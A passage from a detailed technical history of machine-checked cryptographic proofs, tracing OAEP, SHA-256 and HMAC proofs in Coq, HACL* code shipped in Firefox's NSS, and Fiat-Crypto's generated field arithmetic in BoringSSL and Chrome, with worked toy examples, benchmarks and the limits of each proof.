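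One extra computation makes no practical difference, and the corrections to OAEP didn't affect its security either. But many experts had already examined these famous schemes, so their proofs are poor evidence of how many errors remain in less widely read papers.

Readers of a machine-checked proof don't have to check the details of the argument, but they still have to judge the theorem's assumptions and its model of the attacker. Barthe and colleagues acknowledged that all machine-checked security proofs up to 2012 had left out side channels such as timing.

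### SHA-256 and HMAC

In 2013 José Almeida and three colleagues extended the OAEP proof to assembly code. According to Barthe, they used CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the original C program. CompCert's proof didn't cover timing, so they also developed a way to check that the compiler had not introduced branches that depend on secrets.

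Two years later Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, published a proof about OpenSSL's C program for SHA-256, which was already in wide use. SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a message of almost any length into a 32-byte digest. It processes the message in 64-byte blocks and adds a marker byte and an 8-byte record of the length at the end. If more than 55 bytes of the message are left over for the last block, these additions don't fit and the program needs another block. The caller may also supply the message in pieces of any size, so the program has to store incomplete blocks between calls. A proof of functional correctness has to show that the digest is right for every length and every way of dividing up the message.

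Appel's proof links a Coq specification of the hash function to the C program and its assembly code. The specification restates the official standard as a mathematical function. Appel used the Verified Software Toolchain, a set of Coq tools for reasoning about C, to prove that the C program matches the specification. CompCert's own proof links the C program to the assembly code.

The step from the specification to C relies on separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic for programs that use pointers. Its characteristic formula, P ∗ Q, means that memory divides into two non-overlapping parts, with P true of one and Q true of the other. If P describes the stored part of a block and Q describes the running digest, then an instruction that changes only the first part leaves Q true. Without such a rule, the user would have to prove after every write that no other data had changed. The logic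 also establishes memory safety, since a program may touch only memory that its precondition mentions.

This work took several thousand lines of Coq for a few hundred lines of C. The toolchain helps with routine steps, but Barbosa and colleagues classify it as an interactive proof tool, meaning that a person directs the argument.

A correct hash function is not yet a security guarantee. Lennart Beringer, Adam Petcher, Katherine Ye and Appel addressed this in 2015 with a proof about OpenSSL's code for HMAC, a standard MAC built from a hash function H:

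HMAC(k, m) = H(k2 followed by H(k1 followed by m))

The construction resembles NMAC, except that it derives both keys, k1 and k2, by combining a single key k with two fixed constants.

The HMAC work combined a security proof with a correctness proof like the one Appel had given for SHA-256. The team wrote the security proof in the Foundational Cryptography Framework, a Coq library in which games are close to ordinary Coq functions. This proof shows that an efficient attacker can't distinguish HMAC's output from random strings, under standard assumptions about the routine that SHA-256 applies to each block. The correctness proof shows that the C program computes HMAC, and CompCert extends this result to the assembly code.

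All three parts are in Coq, so the proof assistant can check that they fit together. If different tools had produced them, someone would have had to compare the specifications by eye, and the security proof might have been about a slightly different function from the one in the program. The security proof still relies on assumptions about SHA-256 that nobody has proved, and the theorems didn't cover timing.

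### Why browsers took their code from elsewhere

None of this led to verified code in a browser, probably for practical reasons. Proofs in CryptoVerif, CertiCrypt and EasyCrypt were mostly about designs, so browser developers had nothing to install. The SHA-256 and HMAC proofs were about real programs, but those programs were already in OpenSSL, and Firefox and Chrome used other libraries. A proof about one version of a C file doesn't apply to another library's version, or to later revisions of the same file, without further work.

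Speed was a greater obstacle. The theorems applied to the machine code only if CompCert compiled the program, and according to Barbosa and colleagues, verified compilers optimise less than ordinary ones and support fewer kinds of processor. OpenSSL also owes much of its speed to assembly code, which a chain of Perl programs generates for each type of processor. A proof about the C version does not apply to that code, and repeating Appel's work for every assembly version would have taken an enormous amount of work.

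SHA-256 was also a less urgent target than field arithmetic. It uses additions modulo 2^32, which a 32-bit processor performs exactly, and simple bit operations, so it has none of the long carry chains that had caused rare errors in elliptic-curve code.

As far as the main surveys show, no browser ships code checked with EasyCrypt or CryptoVerif. The verified browser code that Barbosa and colleagues listed in 2021 came from HACL*, written in F*, and Fiat Cryptography, built in Coq. In 2026, Barthe also singled out these two projects for their use in widely deployed software.

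Both older tools have still had practical uses. Researchers applied CryptoVerif to the design of TLS 1.3, so browsers run a protocol that it helped to check. Others used EasyCrypt to verify part of Amazon's key management service and, later, ML-KEM. EasyCrypt also provides the proofs for Jasmin, a language for writing fast assembly code. Researchers used the two together to produce the SHA-3 program that met all four of Barbosa and colleagues' conditions.

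HACL* and Fiat Cryptography gave browser developers new C code they could install, which was fast enough to replace the old code and worked with ordinary compilers. But this made those compilers part of the trusted base, a dependence Appel had avoided by using CompCert.

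## 2016–2020: HACL* and the first verified code in Firefox

HACL*, the High-Assurance Cryptographic Library, came out of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University to build verified replacements for the software behind https. According to *Project Everest*, a June 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, the team chose to write new code with proofs in mind, expecting this to be easier than verifying an existing program, as Appel had done with SHA-256.

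The team wrote the library in F*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. A type in F* can include a logical condition, such as "an integer n with n ≥ 0". If a function has this return type, the type checker accepts it only after proving that the result is never negative. The type checker turns such conditions into logical statements and sends them to the SMT solver Z3.

In the 2017 paper that introduced HACL*, Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues counted eleven security advisories for OpenSSL's core primitives since 2016. Six concerned memory errors, three timing leaks, and two wrong results in large-number arithmetic. They set out to prove that HACL* had none of these faults, and left the security of the cryptographic designs to other work. X25519, the key exchange built on Curve25519, was the first of their primitives to reach a browser.

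### Rewriting the standard

The internet document RFC 7748 defines X25519 in prose and pseudocode, which the HACL* team rewrote as 73 lines of F*. A specification doesn't have to be fast and can use integers of any size, so field addition takes one line, which adds the two numbers and takes the remainder modulo 2^255 − 19. Beurdouche and Zinzindohoué show in *HACL⋆, une bibliothèque cryptographique formellement vérifiée dans Firefox* that the main function has only four steps. It decodes 32 bytes into the secret number, decodes another 32 into the public point, multiplies the point by the number, and encodes the result as 32 bytes.

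The multiplication uses the Montgomery ladder, which keeps two points and goes through the secret number bit by bit. At each step it adds the two points and doubles one of them, and the current bit determines which. In the specification this choice is an ordinary "if".

The encoding step must produce a number below 2^255 − 19, because some field elements have two possible forms. In the toy field with modulus 1021, two 5-bit limbs can hold either 2 or 1023, which represent the same element because 1023 leaves the remainder 2. If one machine wrote a shared secret as 2 and the other wrote it as 1023, their keys would differ. In 2014 Adam Langley, a cryptographer at Google, reported that donna, a widely used C program Langley had written, skipped a necessary reduction. Langley then tried to prove that such bugs were absent, but gave up after failing to verify even modular addition with the tools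 of the time. According to Zinzindohoué and colleagues, a program with this mistake can't pass verification in HACL*, because its output doesn't match the specified encoding.

No tool can prove that an F* specification agrees with an English document. The team kept the specifications short enough to compare with the standards by eye, and compiled them to OCaml, a high-level language, to run them on published test cases. These tests have gaps. The usual ones for SHA-256 omit 55-byte messages, the longest whose padding fits in the same block, even though padding mistakes are especially likely at that length.

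### The program and its contract

The specification of X25519 runs, but far too slowly for a browser, so the team wrote a second, fast version in Low*, a subset of F* that corresponds closely to C. Low* programs can use arrays and fixed-size integers, but not lists, unbounded integers or other features with no direct counterpart in C, as Protzenko, Zinzindohoué and colleagues explain in *Verified Low-Level Programming Embedded in F\** (2017). These restrictions apply only to code that will run, so proofs can still use all of F*.

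Addition in the toy field shows how a program relates to its specification. The program below stores each number in two limbs, the upper one in units of 32, and overwrites the first number with the sum.

| Specification in F* | Matching code in C |
|---|---|
| `let prime = 1021` | `void fsum(uint32_t *a, uint32_t *b) {` |
| `let fadd x y = (x + y) % prime` | `a[0] = a[0] + b[0];` |
| | `a[1] = a[1] + b[1]; }` |

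The specification works on whole numbers and takes a remainder. The program works on limbs and never takes one. To connect them, the programmer defines a function, eval, that gives the field element a pair of limbs stands for: a[0] + 32·a[1], modulo 1021. The programmer then gives the Low* version of the program a contract. Before the call, three things must be true:

- a and b each point to two limbs in allocated memory.
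- a and b do not overlap.
- Neither of the two additions exceeds what a 32-bit word can hold.

In return, the program guarantees that it changes only a and that eval of the new a equals fadd applied to the two original numbers. HACL* has a contract of this form for a three-limb sum in Poly1305, a message authentication code.

For the earlier sum of 991 and 191, the program returns the limbs 62 and 35 without carrying. They already represent the right answer, 161, though both are too large for 5 bits. Fast code often postpones carries because they take time. The third condition keeps it from postponing them too long, since every caller must prove that the limbs still have room.

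F* derives the statements that Z3 must prove from the code and the contract. Some are simple, for example that the indices 0 and 1 lie within an array of length 2. The main one is that (a[0] + b[0]) + 32·(a[1] + b[1]) leaves the same remainder as the sum of the original numbers. Z3 may be unable to prove this directly, so the programmer states a general fact about remainders as a lemma, which F* proves first and then uses. If a check fails, the code may be wrong or Z3 may require more hints, and the programmer has to find out which.

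The contract for X25519 covers three 32-byte arrays: the output, the secret and the point. It guarantees that the function changes only the output, and that the output's final contents equal the specification's result for the original secret and point.

The team wrote 1,901 lines of Low* for Curve25519, including proofs. This code also relied on a 3,849-line supporting library and 1,508 lines of large-number arithmetic shared with other primitives. The result was 798 lines of C. Checking all these proofs took about 21 minutes on a workstation, but writing them took far longer. Poly1305, X25519 and the signature scheme Ed25519 required several person-months, whereas a cipher or hash function without large-number arithmetic took about a week.

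For SHA-256, the specification, code and proofs came to about 700 lines, compared with 9,000 lines of Coq in Appel's proof. Z3 accounts for part of the difference. But Appel also had a harder task, verifying existing C code, and his proof didn't depend on a solver being correct.

The proofs also made X25519 slightly faster. The team had modelled their program on donna, and found that donna performed an unnecessary carry in every multiplication. Removing it saved about 3,400 processor cycles per key exchange calculation, or 2.2%. Removing a carry based on tests alone would have been reckless, because some carries matter so rarely that tests can miss them.

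### Integers that a program cannot branch on

The ladder's specification contains an "if" that depends on a secret bit. In the program, a branch like this could reveal the secret key through timing. HACL* rules out such branches by storing public values, such as lengths and counters, as ordinary integers and everything else as a separate type of secret integer.

The secret type is abstract, which means that code outside the integer library can't see how it stores its values and can use them only through the operations that the library provides. Beurdouche and Zinzindohoué describe what the library leaves out:

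- It has no comparison that returns true or false, so a program has nothing to branch on.
- It has no division or remainder, because their running time depends on the numbers on most processors.
- It does not accept a secret integer as an array index or in pointer arithmetic, because the memory address could reveal the secret.

A program can convert a public integer into a secret one but not the reverse. Specifications and proofs can refer to the value of a secret integer because F* erases both before the program runs.

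Programs compare secrets using masks. The library's equality test returns another secret integer, whose bits are all ones if the inputs are equal and all zeros if they are not. A similar mask can replace the instruction "if r is 1021 or more, subtract 1021", which the type checker would reject. The program can set m to all ones if r is at least 1021 and to all zeros otherwise, then compute r − (1021 AND m), where AND keeps only the bits that are one in both numbers. This subtracts either 1021 or 0, using the same instructions in both cases.

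The ladder needs to swap two values or leave them alone, depending on a secret bit. *The HACL* approach*, a post about the method behind Mozilla's verified code, works through a small version of this swap. The specification returns (x, y) if the bit is 0 and (y, x) if it is 1. The program turns the bit into a mask m and computes d = (x XOR y) AND m. XOR gives a one wherever two bits differ. The program then returns x XOR d and y XOR d.

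Suppose x is 1100 and y is 1010 in binary. Then x XOR y is 0110. If m is all ones, d is also 0110, and the program returns 1010 and 1100, the original values swapped. If m is all zeros, so is d, and the program returns x and y unchanged. With a few lemmas, F* and Z3 can prove that the program always matches the specification.

Protzenko and colleagues proved on paper that if a program keeps its secrets in this type and passes the type checker, those secrets don't affect which branches it takes or which memory addresses it accesses. This is the usual definition of constant-time code. The theorem doesn't cover other leaks, such as power consumption. It also assumes that the permitted operations take constant time, but multiplication doesn't on some ARM and older Intel processors. The rules also exclude some legitimate programs. For example, Zinzindohoué and colleagues couldn't verify versions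 of the cipher AES that look up secret values in a table, even if the lookup takes constant time.

### Where the proof stops

The KaRaMeL compiler, called KReMLin until 2022, translates Low* into C. It erases the specifications and proofs, keeps the programmer's names where it can, merges small functions into larger ones and produces readable C. In an example from Protzenko and colleagues, which uses the ChaCha20 cipher, the C code corresponds line by line to the executable part of the Low* program.

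Protzenko and colleagues also proved that the translation preserves a program's results and its sequence of branches and memory accesses. That proof, again on paper, covers only a simplified model of Low* and a subset of C. KaRaMeL is an unverified OCaml program, and *The HACL* approach* calls it probably the weakest link. The trusted base also includes Z3 and the F* type checker. Unlike Coq, F* has no small, separate checker for finished proofs. Researchers later found bugs in both F* and KaRaMeL.

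Even if all these tools are correct, the guarantees end at the C code. C has no separate type for secret integers, so after translation a secret is an ordinary number. Compilers such as GCC or Clang can therefore add a branch that depends on the secret, for instance in place of arithmetic that uses a mask with only two possible values.

A verified compiler would remove part of this risk but make the code much slower. In tests by Zinzindohoué and colleagues, X25519 took more than six times as many cycles when compiled with CompCert (about 981,000) as with GCC (about 155,000). CompCert had no 128-bit integers, which the program needs to hold the product of two 64-bit numbers. Its standard proof did not cover timing leaks, although researchers had built versions that did.

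### Mozilla's conditions

Mozilla wanted to modernise NSS, Firefox's cryptographic library, which contained a lot of old code. It considered a complete redesign, as Google had done with BoringSSL, but decided instead to improve NSS step by step with formal verification, according to its joint talk with the HACL\* team, *HACL\*, in Mozilla Firefox* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2018).

They began with the 64-bit version of X25519, mainly because of its speed. It took less than half as many cycles as OpenSSL's C version and was slightly faster than the version in libsodium, another popular library. Bernstein (2017), who designed Curve25519, said the curve's simplicity was a major reason the verified code was possible.

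In *Shipping (some) HACL*, a 2018 post, a Mozilla engineer set out the conditions for accepting code from HACL*. The code had to be correct, easy to read and change, and at least as fast as the code it replaced. It had to run on every platform that NSS supported, or other code had to remain for the platforms where it didn't. Improvements had to pass easily between the two projects, and the verification tools had to run in Mozilla's automated checks.

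Speed caused little trouble, but reviewers of the generated C asked for clearer variable names and objected to empty branches and instructions that could never run. The researchers addressed many of these complaints by improving KaRaMeL, which also benefited later primitives. The engineer admitted that Mozilla still accepted some needless type conversions and temporary variables that would have failed review in handwritten code.

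Ahman and colleagues write that the readable code also reassured users of HACL* that they could maintain the C themselves, without proofs, if the researchers were no longer available. They consider this one of the main reasons for the library's adoption.

The proofs didn't guarantee that the code would work on every system. NSS runs on many platforms the researchers had never tried, and problems appeared on the Unix-like operating systems BSD and Solaris. The teams fixed them quickly. A C file that gives access to special processor instructions needed several revisions before it worked everywhere.

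Mozilla also had to make sure that nobody changed the verified code by hand. Whenever a developer submits a change to NSS, Mozilla's servers rerun the proofs for the version of HACL* in use, generate the C code and compare it with the files in NSS. Any difference other than formatting makes the check fail. A permanent fix therefore has to be made in HACL* and re-verified before it can reach Firefox.

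Mozilla's engineers still reviewed both the specification and the generated C, and ran their usual tests. Reviewing the C was a sensible precaution while the translator remained unverified, because a mistake in the translator could make the code wrong even if every proof was right. Beurdouche and Zinzindohoué hoped that Mozilla would eventually trust the tools enough to review only the specification.

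### From one primitive to about seventeen

Mozilla's *Verified cryptography for Firefox 57* announced on 13 September 2017 that the new X25519 code had entered Nightly, the test version of Firefox. Mozilla believed that no other major browser had verified cryptographic primitives. It described the new code as almost 20% faster than the old on 64-bit machines, but its figures show a 29% increase, from 15,100 to 19,500 multiplications per second. The code reached ordinary users with Firefox 57 in November.

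At first only 64-bit machines benefited. HACL* could run X25519 on 32-bit processors from the start, but its developers warned that it was about three times slower than code designed for them because it had to emulate 128-bit arithmetic. Mozilla later took its 32-bit version from Fiat-Crypto.

The next additions were ChaCha20, which encrypts data, and Poly1305, which detects tampering. Mozilla's *Performance Improvements via Formally-Verified Cryptography in Firefox* (2020) gives the Firefox versions, and a Mozilla wiki page, *Security/CryptoEngineering/HACL*, lists some of the intermediate steps by NSS version.

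| Release | Code from HACL* | Change in speed, according to Mozilla |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 57 (NSS 3.33) | X25519 for 64-bit machines | "almost 20%" faster |
| Firefox 60 | ChaCha20 and Poly1305 | Not given |
| NSS 3.37 | Poly1305 for 32-bit machines | Not given |
| Firefox 77 | New 64-bit X25519 | About 27% faster |
| Firefox 77 | New ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Twice the throughput on processors with AVX2 instructions |
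| Firefox 79 | The new X25519 on Windows | Not given separately |

The gains in ChaCha20 came from vector instructions, which perform the same operation on several numbers at once. ChaCha20 arranges sixteen 32-bit numbers in a square, so one instruction can process a row of four. In the original HACL* tests, vector instructions reduced the running time from 6.4 to 2.9 cycles per byte.

A vectorised program does its calculations in a different order from the standard, so the team verified it in two stages. They wrote a second specification that used vectors and proved that it always gave the same result as the original. Then they proved that the program matched the vector specification. They still assumed, without proof, that the small C library that provides the vector instructions was correct.

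Different processors handle four, eight or sixteen numbers at a time, and writing a separate proof for each would have involved a lot of repetition. By 2020 the HACL* team could write and verify one general program and have F* generate a version for each vector width. Mozilla said that sharing code this way reduced the work of supporting many platforms.

In July 2020 Mozilla planned to add verified code for the curve P-256 in Firefox 81 and hoped to verify other curves and signatures later. Mozilla's *NSS 3.99 release notes* (2024) list an implementation of EdDSA signatures and a HACL* update under the same work item. NSS also adopted an assembly version of X25519 from Vale, another part of Project Everest. In *Integrate Vale Curve25519*, a request in Mozilla's bug tracker, the developer nkulatova measured 34,217 operations per second with the assembly version, up from 27,756.

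According to Ahman and colleagues, about 17 algorithms in NSS now come from HACL* as C code. The whole library has also grown since 2017, when it had about 7,000 lines of C, generated from nearly 24,000 lines of specifications, Low* code and proofs. The 2026 retrospective gives 212,000 lines of F*, which generate 101,000 lines of C. With assembly code included, it gives 245,000 lines of F* and Vale, which generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Each line of output now takes less source than in 2017, probably in part because one general program can now produce several C versions.

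Most users need only a small part of the library, and Ahman and colleagues say that adoption became much easier once developers could copy a handful of files for the algorithms they wanted instead of installing all of it. Mozilla could therefore replace one primitive at a time and leave the rest of NSS as it was. But Zinzindohoué and colleagues had warned in 2017 that mixing verified and unverified primitives in one library was dangerous. A memory error in the unverified code can overwrite data the verified code uses, and the proofs assume this never happens.

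## 2017–2020: Fiat-Crypto and the verified arithmetic in Chrome

Firefox's X25519 code started as a program that developers wrote by hand and then proved correct. Fiat-Crypto, an MIT project, generated Chrome's counterpart. Its developers wrote general arithmetic algorithms in Coq, proved them correct once, and built a pipeline that turns them into C code for a particular prime and word size, together with a proof that the code is correct.

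Erbsen and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating the same work for every prime. They cite an earlier project that verified multiplication modulo two primes by annotating the code. It needed 27 times as many annotations for 2^255 − 19 as for 2^127 − 1, although the algorithm and the reason it works are the same. P-256, then the most widely used curve in TLS, had no fast verified implementation. A predecessor of HACL* included it but ran more than 100 times slower than ordinary code.

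### From a list of pairs to a C function

The general algorithms store a large number as a list of pairs, each with a weight and a value. In the toy field with prime 1021, the number 100 is [(1, 4), (32, 3)], meaning 4 ones and 3 thirty-twos. The order doesn't matter, and a weight may appear more than once. To multiply two numbers, the algorithm multiplies every pair in one list by every pair in the other, weight by weight and value by value. The proof that this gives the right product takes a few lines of Coq and covers lists of any length.

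For two unknown numbers with limbs a0, a1 and b0, b1, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply all the pairs | (1, a0·b0), (32, a0·b1), (32, a1·b0), (1024, a1·b1) |
| Take out weights divisible by 1024 and divide them by 1024 | (1, a1·b1) |
| Multiply that part by 3 and put it back | (1, a0·b0), (32, a0·b1), (32, a1·b0), (1, 3·a1·b1) |
| Add up the values for each limb | a0·b0 + 3·a1·b1 ones and a0·b1 + a1·b0 thirty-twos |

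Sometimes a weight doesn't match any limb. In the ten-limb form of Curve25519, for example, multiplying two values of weight 2^26 gives a product of weight 2^52, but the nearest limb has weight 2^51. The algorithm then doubles the product and adds it to that limb.

A program that built and searched such lists while it ran would be far too slow. Fiat-Crypto therefore does this work in advance by partial evaluation, which means computing everything that doesn't depend on the unknown inputs. The weights, the number of limbs, 1024 and 3 are known beforehand, so Coq can do all the list handling and leave only arithmetic on the four limbs. Each simplification replaces an expression with an equal one, so the general theorem still applies to the result.

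Coq's built-in simplifier tended to leave lists mixed in with the arithmetic. To prevent this, the developers wrote their functions in continuation-passing style, where each function takes the rest of the calculation as an extra input instead of returning a result. They called this requirement "arbitrary and unfortunate" and planned to replace the simplifier with a verified one of their own.

The simplified program still works on integers of unlimited size. A small compiler, written and proved correct in Coq, then tidies the program and works out the range of every intermediate value by following the permitted input ranges through each operation. It gives each variable the smallest machine word that can hold its range.

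In the toy field, suppose the low limb may be anything from 0 to 31 and the high limb anything from 0 to 39. The user also chooses an order for the carries. Here the program carries from the ones to the thirty-twos, then out of the top and back to the ones, then to the thirty-twos again. The result, with some operations combined to save space, is:

```c
void mul(uint8_t out[2], const uint8_t a[2], const uint8_t b[2]) {
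  uint16_t x0 = a[0]*b[0] + 3*(a[1]*b[1]);
  uint16_t x1 = a[0]*b[1] + a[1]*b[0];
  uint16_t x2 = x1 + (x0 >> 5);
  uint16_t x3 = (x0 & 31) + 3*(x2 >> 5);
  out[0] = x3 & 31;
  out[1] = (x2 & 31) + (x3 >> 5);
}
```

`>> 5` divides by 32 and drops the remainder, and `& 31` keeps only the remainder. For each variable, the table gives the largest value the range analysis allows and the actual value when the program multiplies 100 by 77.

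| Variable | Upper bound | Word size | Value for 100·77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 5524 | 16 bits | 70 |
| x1 | 2418 | 16 bits | 47 |
| x2 | 2590 | 16 bits | 49 |
| x3 | 271 | 16 bits | 9 |
| out[0] | 31 | 8 bits | 9 |
| out[1] | 39 | 8 bits | 17 |

The answer is 9 + 32·17 = 553, which is correct. The outputs stay within the ranges required of the inputs, so a program can use one product directly in the next multiplication. x3 needs 16 bits because 271 is just above 255, the largest number that fits in 8. If both limbs of each input were at most 31, x3 could not exceed 220 and would need only 8 bits.

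The code has no branches and uses only fixed array positions, so it is constant-time under the same assumptions about processors and compilers as HACL*. The last stage prints it as C. For the first version used in BoringSSL, a Python script did this, and nobody had proved the script correct.

The user's choices can affect the speed of the code but not its correctness. In an older description of the Curve25519 files in BoringSSL, only the prime is authoritative, and every other setting is a "compiler hint". If the settings for the toy program left out the last carry, for example, the low limb could reach 271, so the proof that it stays below 32 would fail and the user would have to try another order.

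Range analysis is sometimes too imprecise. Karatsuba's method, a fast way of multiplying large numbers, uses expressions such as (a + b)(c + d) − ac. This can't be negative if the four numbers aren't, but an analysis based only on the range of each term has to allow for a negative result. The developer can therefore write the equivalent expression ad + bc + bd beside it. Coq proves that the two are equal, and the compiler takes the range from the second but generates code for the first.

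### A separate template for P-256

The reduction trick works well for Curve25519 because 2^255 can be replaced with just 19. The prime for P-256 is 2^256 − 2^224 + 2^192 + 2^96 − 1, so 2^256 has to be replaced with a 224-bit number, which shortens the result very little. For P-256, Fiat-Crypto instead uses Montgomery's method, which works for any odd modulus.

Montgomery's method replaces ordinary division by the prime with repeated division by the size of a limb. In the toy field, dividing 70 by 32 leaves a remainder, but adding a multiple of 1021 doesn't change which field element a number represents. Since 70 + 2·1021 = 2112 = 32·66, the answer is 66. A program finds the multiplier 2 from the lowest limb alone, then divides by 32 by dropping that limb. To make up for these divisions, it stores every number a as a·R modulo the prime, where R is a fixed power of two.

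The generated 64-bit code for P-256 uses four limbs of 64 bits each, which leaves no spare room for postponed carries. Much of the general proof still applied, because the developers could treat carries and the two halves of a product as extra pairs in the list. They also had to prove that the running total never outgrows the space for it. The script for that proof is only 15 lines long, but they admit that its length doesn't reflect how hard it was to find the right bound.

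### How fast the generated code was

Erbsen and colleagues first measured X25519 on an Intel laptop processor, averaging 15,000 consecutive runs:

| Implementation | Processor cycles |
|---|---|
| amd64-64, handwritten assembly | 151,586 |
| Fiat-Crypto, 64-bit, with one extra optimisation | 152,195 |
| sandy2x, handwritten assembly | 154,313 |
| HACL*, 64-bit | 154,982 |
| donna, 64-bit C | 168,502 |
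| Fiat-Crypto, 64-bit, standard output | 174,637 |
| Fiat-Crypto, 32-bit | 310,585 |
| donna, 32-bit C | 529,812 |

The extra optimisation replaces 19·(a·b) with (19·a)·b. Multiplying a·b by 19 is slow because a·b needs 128 bits, whereas 19·a fits in 64. The developers applied this change by hand for this one prime, and Coq checked that it preserved the result. They cautioned that a small change in compiler or processor could change the ranking of the five fastest programs. The generated version had a much clearer advantage on 32-bit code, where it took 41% fewer cycles than donna.

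The results for P-256 were weaker, although the generated code was the first verified P-256 code fast enough to compete with ordinary C. In a test of a single point addition, the best generated version took 1,143 cycles, about the same as the 1,151 for OpenSSL's C code. It reached that speed only with Intel's compiler. With Clang, the best time was 1,343 cycles, 17% more than OpenSSL's. Handwritten assembly called nistz256 took only about 550 to 650 cycles.

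Fiat-Crypto also exposed the risk of trusting a compiler. When the developers first ran the P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because GCC 7.1.1 had translated it incorrectly. Clang 4.0 crashed on the same code. Later versions of both compilers handled it.

The broadest test covered about 80 primes from the archives of a mailing list on elliptic curves. A Python script of fewer than 300 lines chose the settings for each prime based on how people had written it. Each measurement ran 1,000 multiplications of a point by a 256-bit number and kept the fastest result from up to three generated versions. The 64-bit tests used an Intel desktop processor and the 32-bit tests an Android phone.

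The generated code was between 1.25 and 10 times as fast as GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, even when GMP used functions whose running time depends on the data. On the 64-bit machine, it was 5.8 times as fast for Curve25519's prime and 3 times as fast for P-256's. GMP has to work for any modulus, so specialised code ought to be faster. The result is therefore better evidence of how little work a new prime required than of how the code compares with code written by an expert. The pipeline produced no 64-bit code for two of the larger primes, and some successful runs took all night.

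### Into BoringSSL and Chrome

Erbsen, the paper's first author, prepared the code for BoringSSL. Adam Langley, who had once tried and failed to verify modular addition, reviewed the changes.

The existing code that would call the new arithmetic broke its rules. Erbsen (2017) explained in *curve25519* that the Ed25519 signature code and another routine passed limbs outside the permitted ranges to field operations. In the toy program, for example, adding two outputs without carrying gives limbs of up to 62 and 78, but the proof for multiplication allows only 31 and 39. Replacing the old signed arithmetic with unsigned arithmetic then caused tests to fail.

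Erbsen introduced separate types for numbers with tight and loose ranges, inserted the missing carries, and added assertions to check the ranges before and after each operation. BoringSSL merged this change, which slowed Ed25519 by about 2%, on 3 November 2017. The assertions catch a mistake only when a test triggers it, so they don't prove that callers always meet the range conditions.

The generated arithmetic for Curve25519 then went into BoringSSL's *curve25519*. This first change added assurance but did not make the code faster. In a 32-bit build, the old code performed about 3,550 multiplications of an arbitrary point per second, while the new code performed 3,547, 3,530 and 3,015 in three runs. Checking an Ed25519 signature became about 5% slower.

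P-256 followed on 11 December 2017. In *ec/p256.c*, Erbsen (2017) reported that speed on 64-bit machines changed by less than the variation between runs. On a 32-bit phone, key exchange fell from 241 to 146 operations per second. Erbsen attributed the slowdown to constant-time point multiplication, which replaced code whose running time varied with its inputs. BoringSSL kept the faster old code for checking signatures because that involves only public data.

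The Curve25519 code first shipped in Chrome 64 and the P-256 code in Chrome 65, both released in early 2018. The BoringSSL branch for Chrome 64 still contained the older assembly for X25519 on 64-bit Intel-compatible processors.

Because Fiat-Crypto generates code, David Benjamin, a BoringSSL developer, was able to use it in January 2018 to produce a 64-bit version of the Curve25519 arithmetic without consulting its developers. Benjamin (2018) reports in *Use 51-bit limbs from fiat-crypto in 64-bit* that Ed25519 signing speed with Clang rose from 24,881 to 45,353 operations per second. He had written a few functions by hand to redistribute bits between limbs, and warned that they needed more review.

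BoringSSL then deleted its old X25519 assembly because the C code was faster for a full key exchange. The assembly was still about 9% faster at multiplying an arbitrary point, but the C code was more than twice as fast at multiplying the standard starting point, for which it could use a precomputed table. A browser needs one multiplication of each kind per key exchange. The timings in BoringSSL's *Remove x86_64 x25519 assembly* work out to about 10,200 key exchanges per second for the C code and about 7,500 for the assembly.

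BoringSSL kept nistz256 for P-256 on servers, where speed mattered most and operators could install fixes quickly. The build settings in *ec/p256.c* selected assembly on 64-bit Intel-compatible processors unless assembly was disabled or the build was configured for small code size. Chrome's P-256 code can therefore differ from the code in other BoringSSL builds.

Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of all HTTPS connections opened by browsers used their code. Chrome 65 and later had about 60% of the market, according to a web statistics site, and Benjamin told them that 90% of Chrome's connections used X25519 or P-256. They multiplied the two figures to get 54%. The estimate is rough and counts a connection if any of its arithmetic came from Fiat-Crypto. Google also used BoringSSL in Android and on most of its servers, so a Google search in Chrome probably ran the code at both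 ends.

### What the proofs left out

By June 2020 the verified part of BoringSSL's Curve25519 code was still only the lowest layer:

| Layer | Tasks | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Outer functions | Creating keys, agreeing on a shared secret, signing and checking signatures | Handwritten |
| Arithmetic for signatures | Calculations modulo a second prime, the number of points in the group | Handwritten |
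| Points on the curve | Adding and doubling points, multiplying a point by a secret number | Handwritten |
| Other field operations | Inversion, copying, conditional swaps, testing for zero | Mostly handwritten, calling generated code where needed |
| Basic field arithmetic | Adding, subtracting, multiplying, squaring, carrying, converting to and from bytes | Generated, with proofs |

Chrome's Montgomery ladder, the loop that multiplies a point by the secret key in X25519, was handwritten C that called verified functions thousands of times. Fiat-Crypto's theorems showed only that each of these calls was correct, whereas HACL*'s theorem for Firefox covered the whole calculation from input bytes to output bytes. Fiat-Crypto's theorems also did not cover the ciphers and hash functions in Chrome's connections.

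The P-256 file had further gaps. Its conversions to and from bytes were handwritten, as were the helper functions for adding with a carry and multiplying two words, which all the generated code depended on. Even the generated 32-bit functions for subtraction and negation lacked a complete proof. According to a comment in BoringSSL's file, Coq had looped for unknown reasons while producing them. The developers used the same template by another method, but didn't connect its proof to the proof for the rest of the pipeline.

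According to a comment in Debian's *p256.c*, a later copy of the file, the Fiat-Crypto team transcribed the operations for adding and doubling points into Coq and proved the transcriptions correct for all suitable fields. The proofs did not cover timing or what happens when inputs and outputs share memory. They also applied only to the transcriptions, so the C version could still contain a mistake.

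The version merged in December 2017 appears to contain such a mistake. The usual formula for adding two points fails when the points are equal, so the C function switches to doubling in that case. It stores the doubled point in temporary variables but returns without copying it to the output, so the caller gets the wrong point even if all the field arithmetic is correct. According to the code comments, this case never arises when a program multiplies a single point by a number, as in a key exchange, which would explain why ordinary use didn't reveal the error.

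The same special case could also leak information, because the function checked for equal points by testing several values in turn and stopping at the first test that failed. Benjamin (2019) pointed out in *Avoid leaking intermediate states in point doubling special case* that this could reveal intermediate values through a small side channel, and changed the code. Fiat-Crypto's generated code has no branches, but the handwritten code around it was constant-time only if its programmers had followed the rules for writing such code.

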